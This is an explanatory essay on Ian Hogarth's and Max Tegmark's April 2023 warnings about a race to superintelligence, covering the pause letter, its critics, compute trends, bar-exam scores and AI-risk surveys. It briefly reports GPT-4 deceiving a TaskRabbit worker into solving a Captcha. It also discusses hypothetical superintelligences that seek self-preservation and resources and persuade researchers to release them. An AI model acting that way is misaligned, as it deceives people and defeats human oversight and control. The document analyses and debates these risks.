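# Ian Hogarth's and Max Tegmark's April 2023 essays on the race to superintelligence

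## AI risk in the news in spring 2023 and the two authors

In April 2023, two essays in large news outlets warned that companies were racing to build artificial intelligence that could end human life. The British investor Ian Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times on 13 April. TIME published "The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI" by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 25 April. Both men argued that competition is driving AI companies towards machines far more intelligent than people, and that the companies may build them before anyone knows how to control them.

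Hogarth wrote that the technology could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads highlighted this passage in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). In *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Noor Al-Sibai quoted his description of companies running "towards a finish line" without understanding what lies past it. Tegmark wrote, "No player can pause alone."

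The reasoning is the same as in an arms race. If one company stops out of caution, its rivals take its customers and best researchers, and one of them builds the dangerous system anyway. So each company carries on, even if all of them would prefer that everybody stopped. The argument holds only if the system at the end of the race is dangerous and nobody outside the companies is about to make them stop together. Most of the public quarrel that spring was about the danger, especially whether a danger from future machines deserved attention at all.

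### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that humans can. Tegmark uses a definition in which AGI can learn and perform most of these tasks, "including AI development". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he leads, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI systems compete with the best humans at almost any task. Including AI development matters because a machine that can do the work of AI researchers might help design its own successors, which is the starting point of what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

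Superintelligence means general intelligence far beyond the human level. "God-like AI" is Hogarth's term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might want clean floors but score the machine on how much dust it picks up. The machine would then score best by tipping the dust back onto the carpet and collecting it again. This would happen because the maker specified a goal that only resembled the intended one, not because the machine was faulty or hostile. The owner of a vacuum cleaner can notice the problem and switch it off, but people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could do the same with a superintelligent system.

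Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of a word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per adjustable number per fragment of text. GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 300 billion fragments. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Compute became important in the policy debate because a regulator can, at least in principle, count it before the finished model exists.

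### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By early February, Microsoft had announced an investment of about $10 billion in the company, and Google had declared an internal "code red" over the threat to its search business. Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that rival firms rushed to release similar products. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Microsoft researchers with early access wrote that they saw "sparks" of AGI in it.

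OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document on the model's risks. It describes how testers got GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reports that the card also lists the concern that companies and states racing to deploy their own large models might neglect safety. Both April essays, which appeared a month after the card, centre on this worry.

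The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was dated 22 March and became public on Tuesday 28 March. The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

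During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors were to check compliance, so that any system following the rules would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very high for software that, according to the Future of Life Institute, its makers could not understand or predict. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It did not ask for an end to AI research in general or for companies to withdraw products already on sale.

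The Future of Life Institute conceded that this long list of work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. It mainly hoped that the leading companies would coordinate. Its staff believed that these companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public promise by all of them at once would relieve that pressure. As a precedent, they pointed to biologists in the 1970s, who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed rules for them, though those biologists did not have $10 billion investments to protect.

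### The signatures and the critics

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute's staff had consulted on the text. On 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatories, while Akhil reported over 30,000. The two figures probably differ because the institute had stopped displaying new names until it could check them. In August 2026 the counter on the institute's page stood at 31,810.

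Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters signed it under false names. Vice reported in *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* that the early list included people impersonating OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, China's president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. The institute removed the false names and began verifying signatories directly.

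Some of the real signatories had reservations. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. A signature on the letter is therefore good evidence that someone was worried about the speed of AI development, but weaker evidence that they wanted the pause. Vice found employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft on the list but nobody from OpenAI. In mid-April Altman complained that the letter left out most of the technical detail on where a pause was needed, and said that an early version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5.

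More damaging criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The letter opens with the statement that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the first item in the supporting footnote is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, issued a joint reply. They agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the harms are already here, that they come from people and corporations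 deploying automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Tegmark answered through Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not the whole letter. This defence fails for "Stochastic Parrots", because its authors rejected that very sentence. Bender told her followers that the risks in their paper had never been about AI that was too powerful. She listed the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the institute also cited, similarly complained that her research concerned AI already in use, which could worsen threats such as nuclear war without approaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California,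 was also cited in the footnote and stood by the letter.

On the larger question, the two sides were closer than they sounded. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and said that work on these did not exclude work on future systems. At a press conference on 29 March, Tegmark described the current risk as losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies", which was close to Bender's own view. But the institute's reply did not answer Gebru's valid point that a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would leave GPT-4 on the market, along with the low-paid labour and data-gathering she objected to. Such a pause would therefore do very little for people who worry mainly about today's products.

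Mitchell also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers consider training compute a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every training run above some threshold. This method is sensible, but in March 2023 outsiders could only estimate where the threshold lay because, as Akhil pointed out, OpenAI had broken with custom and withheld GPT-4's technical details.

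Others suspected a commercial motive. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

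Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk, and had been warning about superintelligence for some two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME published on 29 March, he argued that AI capabilities were advancing far faster than alignment, that solving alignment could take decades, and that if companies built a superintelligent system under present conditions "everyone will die". He thought a six-month pause would not help much, and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies.

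Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement drew the most attention. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Vice wrote in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that he wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. This overstates his position. He accepted the risk that a conventional strike might escalate but did not propose threatening a nuclear one, and he later added notes to clarify this. His position is still extreme, and some people who shared his fears recoiled from it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers take AI risk seriously, one commenter was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

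Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing within days. Another commenter on the forum compared a clip of the briefing to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 satire in which scientists struggle to get people to take an approaching comet seriously. A few weeks later, Tegmark built his essay around the same film and linked to Yudkowsky's article as a rare example of a mainstream outlet discussing superintelligence.

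By the time Hogarth's essay appeared, newspaper readers had read calls for a six-month pause and an indefinite ban, as well as the view that both were a distraction.

### Hogarth and Tegmark before April 2023

Hogarth was an investor who had studied information engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning for his master's degree. He co-founded Songkick, a live-music company, in 2007 and the venture capital firm Plural in 2021. By 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had set up and which was building its own large models. He therefore owned part of a company in the race that he wanted to slow.

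Hogarth had produced the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, with the investor Nathan Benaich since 2018. In June 2018 he published an essay called "AI Nationalism", in which he predicted that machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics as states competed over it. In the race he described in 2023, companies were in the lead rather than states. Longreads recommended the 2023 essay for its expertise and unexpectedly personal tone.

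Tegmark, a professor of physics at MIT, came to the subject from cosmology. He had written *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI. He was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded in 2014 with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The institute works on what it regards as extreme, large-scale risks from technology. Before the pause letter, its best-known work on AI was the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, guidelines named after the same Californian conference centre as the biologists' rules.

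Both men had signed the pause letter, so neither was a neutral observer of the argument it started. Hogarth was one of thousands of signatories, while Tegmark ran the organisation that wrote the letter. In TIME, Tegmark complained that neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had agreed to the six-month pause his organisation had proposed.

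## Hogarth's Financial Times essay and the first responses to it

Hogarth began his essay with a dinner in February 2023 at the London flat of an AI researcher. He asked a guest who had made important contributions to the field how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth defined AGI as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He wrote that not everyone shared the guest's view and that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

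Hogarth then asked the guest whether he ought to be warning people. The man was clearly struggling with his responsibility but, in a phrase Al-Sibai quotes, seemed "pulled along by the rapidity of progress". Hogarth thought of his four-year-old son, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the guest was right about the date, but the essay's urgency does. One unnamed dinner guest's remark is thin evidence for that date. Hogarth had better evidence in the speed at which models had grown and improved.

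### The growth in compute

Hogarth wrote that the compute used to train AI models had increased by a factor of 100 million in ten years. His table shows the same increase, from 10¹⁶ in 2012 to 10²⁴. That is about 26.6 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every two years, would have produced 32-fold growth over the same decade.

Hogarth mistakenly labelled these figures as floating-point operations per second, but they are totals for a whole training run. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of the time, performed about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a computer running at 10²⁴ per second would have been about a million times as fast. Frontier would have taken just under twelve days to perform a total of 10²⁴ operations.

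His figure for 2012 is also doubtful. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone models and fits trend lines to the estimates. The line for 2012 to 2022 starts at 10¹⁷, ten times Hogarth's figure. Another, covering only September 2012 to December 2017, does start at 10¹⁶, so his number has some support. The starting point of a fitted line depends on which models and years are included.

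| Series | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's table, ten years from 2012 | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 4.5 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012 to 2022 | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²² | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, September 2012 to December 2017 | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²³ | 9.9 months |

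The more serious problem is that Hogarth seems to have compared an ordinary model at the start with a record-breaking one at the end. His final figure of 10²⁴ matches the level that Sevilla and colleagues found for record-setting models, which used more compute than any model before them. But the trend for such models was already at 6 × 10¹⁶ in 2009. Using record-setting models at both ends gives growth of less than 17 million-fold over Hogarth's decade, or a doubling time of at least five months.

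This correction does little harm to his argument, since 17 million-fold growth is still extraordinary. The last row of the table is potentially a bigger problem, because it suggests that the largest models, which matter most for his case, were growing at about half the general pace by 2022. However, the researchers had only 16 of these models and warned that the slowdown might be noise. It probably was, since the research group Epoch AI now finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a later model from Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 500 times the top figure in Hogarth's table.

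### The bar exam

Compute matters to Hogarth's argument only if more of it makes models more capable. One of his examples was the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. OpenAI reported in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 213, around the 10th.

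Martínez (2024) argues in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the 90th percentile overstated GPT-4's performance. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the figure, but the figure fits the results of the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier to outscore. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it scored slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays.

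Even the essay marks are open to doubt, because the graders compared GPT-4's answers with a set of good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. But GPT-4 could have passed with much lower essay marks. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, a result that Martínez reproduced, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach the most common pass mark of 270, and the graders gave it 140.

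GPT-4 almost certainly did pass the bar exam, and it still improved greatly on GPT-3.5. Martínez estimated a rise from about the 2nd percentile to the 62nd among first-time candidates. It is harder to say how much this tells us about legal work, because a model trained on a huge amount of text in effect takes a closed-book exam with the books open, and legal work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

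### Why the founders race

Hogarth found it strange that the people building these systems were among those most afraid of them. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, and in early 2023 Altman had said that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us". From his conversations with industry leaders and their public statements, Hogarth concluded that they sincerely expected success to be very good for humanity. He also thought they wanted to be remembered for it and had persuaded themselves that the result would be better for everyone if their own organisation controlled it.

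This list of motives does not include money, which makes the race harder to stop. A founder who trusts only himself with the technology has more reason to speed up as his fear of it grows, because a rival's victory looks worse to him, and taking away the profits would not remove that reason.

### Alignment and the people working on it

Hogarth described "two paths to disaster". One is already harming particular groups of people, while the other could quickly affect all life on Earth. He illustrated the second with an example from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell. In it, the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing that badly specified goals are dangerous, the UN requires that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The system designs a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere,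 and people suffocate. Longreads reprinted the example when it recommended the essay.

This story is a better illustration than one about a careless request because the UN officials are careful. They add the conditions they can think of, but they miss one, and the omission is fatal. A list of conditions can always be incomplete, and a more powerful system can find more unusual solutions that the list doesn't rule out.

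Hogarth thought researchers had made very little progress on this problem and that most of what they had done was cosmetic. Companies had learned to sometimes stop a model from showing some of its bad behaviour to the public, but determined testers kept getting around the restrictions. He also quoted Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who had asked on 17 March 2023 whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy. Days later, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to a wide range of other companies' software.

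He blamed this partly on staffing. In 2021, he wrote, fewer than 100 researchers were working on alignment across the core AGI laboratories. Alignment researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's, compared with 42% at Anthropic, in which he held shares.

These figures come from his own annual survey. Hogarth and Benaich (2021), in *State of AI Report*, counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven organisations, some of which were university laboratories. Their summary gives fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers for the major AI laboratories alone, so Hogarth understated his case on this point. The count also left out people working on nearer-term safety problems, so it does not show how many employees were working on AI safety in a broader sense. Percentages can also make a small company's effort look larger than it is. Anthropic was new in 2021, and 42%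 of its staff was not many people.

By April 2023 the numbers were also out of date. The next edition of the same survey, which State of AI Report (2022) announced about six months before the essay appeared, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the earlier count covered only alignment. Still, readers would have benefited from seeing this newer, less alarming figure, which came from Hogarth's own project. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has since grown to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Even these larger numbers are small for a problem that, on Hogarth's account, decides whether humanity survives.

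### China

Anyone who proposes slowing down American and British companies has to say what China would do. Hogarth thought China was unlikely to win the race, for two reasons. He did not expect the Chinese Communist Party to let a company build a system that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping or destabilise society. American export controls had also cut China off from the most advanced chips, which the largest training runs needed.

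Sarah O'Connor found this side of the essay geopolitically naive, and the argument does have a gap. Both of Hogarth's reasons help explain why China would lose a race if Western companies kept going, but he wanted those companies to slow down, which could let China overtake them. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because a party that would never allow a private company to own such a machine might be happy to own one itself. To make his plan safe for the West, Hogarth needed either a treaty that included China or chip controls that would hold for as long as the slowdown lasted.

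### Hogarth's proposals

Hogarth wanted to treat attempts to build God-like AI like gain-of-function research, and narrowly useful AI like new drugs. In gain-of-function research, scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments place very strict limits on this work and have sometimes halted it altogether. The rules for new drugs are lighter, and require a series of clinical trials before a regulator allows a drug on sale.

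He took the stricter half further in a thought experiment called "The Island". Researchers who wanted to build God-like AI would have to work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. The work would be illegal elsewhere, and nobody could sell a system off the Island until it was provably safe. In 2023 no one knew how to prove that a large neural network was safe, so the Island might have amounted to an indefinite ban on commercial use. Isolating the facility from networks would not remove every danger, because the researchers would still be talking to the system, and a superintelligent one might persuade one of them to let it out.

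Hogarth pointed to Cern, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that governments have run together since the 1950s, as a real precedent. He wanted a practical plan to turn the leading AI companies into a similar organisation, which would take the profit motive out of dangerous research. Cern is a good example of countries sharing the cost of very expensive equipment, but it is a weaker precedent for control. The Island would need a monopoly and a great deal of secrecy, whereas Cern publishes its results openly and physicists elsewhere remain free to build accelerators.

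Both ideas would take years to negotiate, so Hogarth also suggested a faster measure, in which governments would regulate access to the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. He expected the laboratories to receive new hardware during 2023 and to train models in 2024 with as much as 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones, which left governments until the end of 2023 to act. That forecast was well above his own trend of one doubling every 4.5 months, at which compute would have grown about 22-fold between the essay and the end of 2024.

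Other proposals needed no new institutions. Legislators could question the heads of the laboratories under oath at hearings about when they expected to build God-like AI, what security problems they had found in current models, and how confident they were of achieving alignment. Independent experts could cross-examine them, and employees could put the same questions to their bosses. Hearings were probably the most useful proposal for the effort involved, since even hostile lawmakers can hold them, and they would have produced information that the other proposals depended on.

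Hogarth also urged the laboratories to coordinate more closely or even merge their efforts, citing a willingness to "merge and assist" in OpenAI's charter. But OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it only if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The promise therefore requires no action from a company that thinks it is in the lead.

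Towards the end, Hogarth promised to keep investing in start-ups that worked on alignment and safety or built narrowly useful AI, but no longer in those that added to the race. He admitted that Anthropic, for all its alignment research, was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. People who want God-like AI often talk about curing cancer, and Hogarth explained why he understood that hope. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, learned in 2012 that she had an incurable brain tumour, and the family hoped for a new treatment until she died in 2015. He still thought the risks of continuing without proper governance were too high, and he expected that only a catastrophe would wake up the public and governments.

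### The first responses

John Thornhill, the founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, soon called the AI Cern "a smart idea" in a column for the same newspaper. The column also appeared online as Today in the Markets' *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. Thornhill found it hard to imagine governments creating such an agency quickly, but he thought it madness to rely on profit-driven companies alone to protect society while they pursued AGI, however remote the possibility. He wanted existing regulators to deal with the immediate problems under existing law, and saw Hogarth's proposal as a matter for the longer-term debate. That approach fits the slow pace of international agreements better than it does Hogarth's deadline of a few months.

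Longreads called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying". Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, also liked it, but they had worried about AI for years and mostly agreed with Hogarth already. One of them noted how much of the essay dealt with alignment, thought it got a lot right and found the ending moving.

The left-wing British outlet Novara Media interviewed Hogarth in May 2023 for *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth*. The questions cover the millions of jobs that AI might automate, how soon AGI might arrive, and whether capitalism makes the risks better or worse. The last is a good question for Hogarth, who assumes in his Cern proposal that profit is a large part of the problem. But his own account of the founders suggests that a publicly owned laboratory led by the same people might race just as hard.

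### The dispute over the term "God-like AI"

Hogarth explained his unusual vocabulary by writing that "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent". He added that nobody had built such a system yet and that it was exceptionally difficult to predict when somebody would.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter essay written in 2023 and published about two years later, a critic who had invested in one AI start-up thought the phrase showed that Hogarth wanted an emotional debate rather than a rational one. The critic also accused him of asking only when AGI would arrive, although some experts still doubted that it was possible. The critic feared that talk of a God-like machine would drive religious people out of the discussion and encourage a witch-hunt among the superstitious.

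The same critic objected to Russell's story of the oceans. Someone would have to connect the computer to machinery that could make and release the catalyst, and the critic argued that this person would be responsible for the result. Blaming the machine would let the guilty people and companies escape. The warning about liability is sensible, and the critic is right that the story takes the machine's access to the physical world for granted. But the objection does not answer Russell, because no court could punish anyone if there were too little oxygen left for people to survive.

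James O'Sullivan made a more political version of the complaint about language in "The Politics of Superintelligence", published in Noema magazine in December 2025. He argued that talk of superintelligence presents a speculative future as inevitable, and that this gives authority to the companies and experts who claim they can build or contain it. This criticism doesn't fit Hogarth well, because he used the word "God-like" to argue that these companies should lose control of the technology, and he wanted governments to question their leaders under oath. It applies better to an executive who describes his product as nearly divine and then asks the public to trust him with it.

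Hogarth's reason for using the term has some merit. "AGI" sounds like a technical standard, and most newspaper readers in April 2023 would have passed over it. If a machine could outthink everyone and act on the world by itself, a calm name for it would mislead people too.

Hogarth offered "God-like AI" as a better name for AGI, but defined it as "a superintelligent computer", which is much more than a machine that can do what people do. The guest at the dinner had said that AGI was possible from now onwards. A reader who treats the two terms as equivalent will think the guest said this about a superintelligent computer.

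The loose definition would also cause legal problems. Under the Island proposal, building God-like AI outside the Island would be a crime, so a company would need to know before training a model whether it would be God-like. The critic in *Artificial Intelligence* predicted that any attempt to define the forbidden kind of AI would fail miserably. A court could at least measure whether a company had exceeded a limit on training compute, although such a limit would catch some harmless models and miss any dangerous model that needed less compute.

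## Tegmark's TIME essay and the objections to its claims

In *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months and kill everyone. The American president ignores them at first, then launches a mission to deflect the comet, then calls it back because a technology billionaire has found valuable minerals inside. The billionaire's plan to break up the comet and mine it fails, and the comet hits. The title is a slogan of the president's supporters, who refuse to look at the comet even when it is visible.

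The film's makers intended it as a satire about climate change, but Tegmark thought it parodied the reaction to AI even better. He replaced the film's comet with an asteroid and organized his essay under thirteen excuses for ignoring it, beginning with "There is no asteroid". Each excuse stands for a reason people give for ignoring superintelligence, and he answered most of them in a paragraph or two.

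### The excuses and Tegmark's answers

People often told Tegmark that human-level machines were impossible because intelligence is something mysterious that only brains have. He called this "carbon chauvinism" and argued that intelligence is information processing, so it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. He invited doubters to publicly name the tasks that AI would never be able to do. The challenge was fair, and there are far fewer tasks they could safely name now.

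Others thought the danger was too far off to matter. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Tegmark replied by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had recently cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less.

Tegmark used the extinction of the West African black rhino to answer people who expected superintelligence to be harmless. Humans wiped it out "not because we were rhino-haters", he wrote, but because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for the animals' land and horns. He argued that a superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources to help it reach that goal. It might remove the oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, although Tegmark thought it more likely that people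 would die from some side effect they could not predict.

Tegmark's rhino example is a good answer to the view that only a hateful or conscious machine could be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that a machine would seek power, because engineers have some influence over what the AI systems they train pursue, whereas the rhinos had no influence over people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Tegmark also wrote that humans had killed off 83% of wild mammals, but that figure refers to their total weight, not the number of species.

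Against the excuse that the industry had already taken precautions, he set a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI, which he presented as conventional wisdom:

- Don't teach it to code, because that helps it improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people.
- Don't give it a public API, a connection that lets anyone build the model into their own software.
- Don't start an arms race, which rewards speed over safety.

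By April 2023 the industry had broken every rule on the list. Tegmark believed that the companies' leaders meant well but could not resist the commercial and geopolitical pressure. He did not weigh how much less useful a chatbot would be if it could not write code, look anything up or work inside other programs. The companies could point to millions of customers who wanted those features.

In the film, the comet's minerals are a reason not to deflect it. Tegmark agreed that superintelligence could be immensely valuable and might end disease and poverty, if somebody aligned it first. He answered the fear that China would build it before America by arguing that a six-month pause would not change the outcome, and that the contest was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

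Six months is a short delay, but Tegmark also admitted that safety researchers had no trustworthy plan for controlling superintelligence. If they need ten years to find one, the worry about China returns. The suicide-race argument applies to a delay of any length, but it will persuade only governments that already expect to lose control of superintelligence, not those that trust their own engineers.

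Tegmark told people who thought superintelligence was inevitable that not trying is the best guarantee of failure, which is more of a slogan than an argument. He gave a better answer in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), where he pointed out that people have not built every technology that promised profit and power.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

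Tegmark opened his essay by asking how humanity would respond if half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI the same odds. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey behind this figure in the summer of 2022, and its lead researcher published the first results that August (Grace, 2022).

AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. In one question, described in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome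 was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

Grace and colleagues report that 559 people answered this question, so about 268 of them gave 10% or more. Because "extremely bad" might include disasters short of extinction, AI Impacts also asked smaller groups one of two more explicit questions. It repeated the survey in October 2023, and 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals took part.

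| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | At least 10%, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | At least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | under half | 1,321 | 47% |
| Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 41% |

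Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, fact-checked the claim about half of AI researchers, which other speakers were also repeating that spring. Mathias Sundin, who writes for the optimistic news site Warp News, also fact-checked it. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, he traced the claim to the survey question about failing to control AI. Only 162 people answered that question, which he called a response rate of 4%.

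The count is right, but "response rate" is misleading. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers show most questions to a random part of the sample to keep the survey short, so the other respondents had not refused to answer. Tegmark may not have been using that question, since he did not mention a failure of control and 48% of 559 people also rounds to half.

Tegmark's sentence was still inaccurate. In the 2022 survey, 149 people answered the question closest to his wording, and fewer than half of them gave a probability of 10% or more. An accurate sentence would still have alarmed most readers of TIME. He could have written that about half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if machines ever outperform people at everything.

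Nobody knows what the 83% who did not reply would have said. In defence of the sampling, AI Impacts notes that its invitations do not mention risk and that it pays people to take part. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. That would be surprising if worried researchers had been much more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a much higher median, about 50%, among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the danger and were surveyed before the speakers began.

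This defence works better for 2023, when 95% of participants finished the survey, than for 2022, when only 73% did. But even if all 179 people who took part in 2022 and did not answer the question about outcomes had given the worst outcome a probability below 10%, the share giving it 10% or more would still be large, at 36%.

Other critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume the arrival of machines that not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully.

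His last point is the most damaging, because small changes in wording can greatly change such guesses. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. They also cite a 2022 forecasting study in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. The surveys are good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the chance is 10% rather than 1%.

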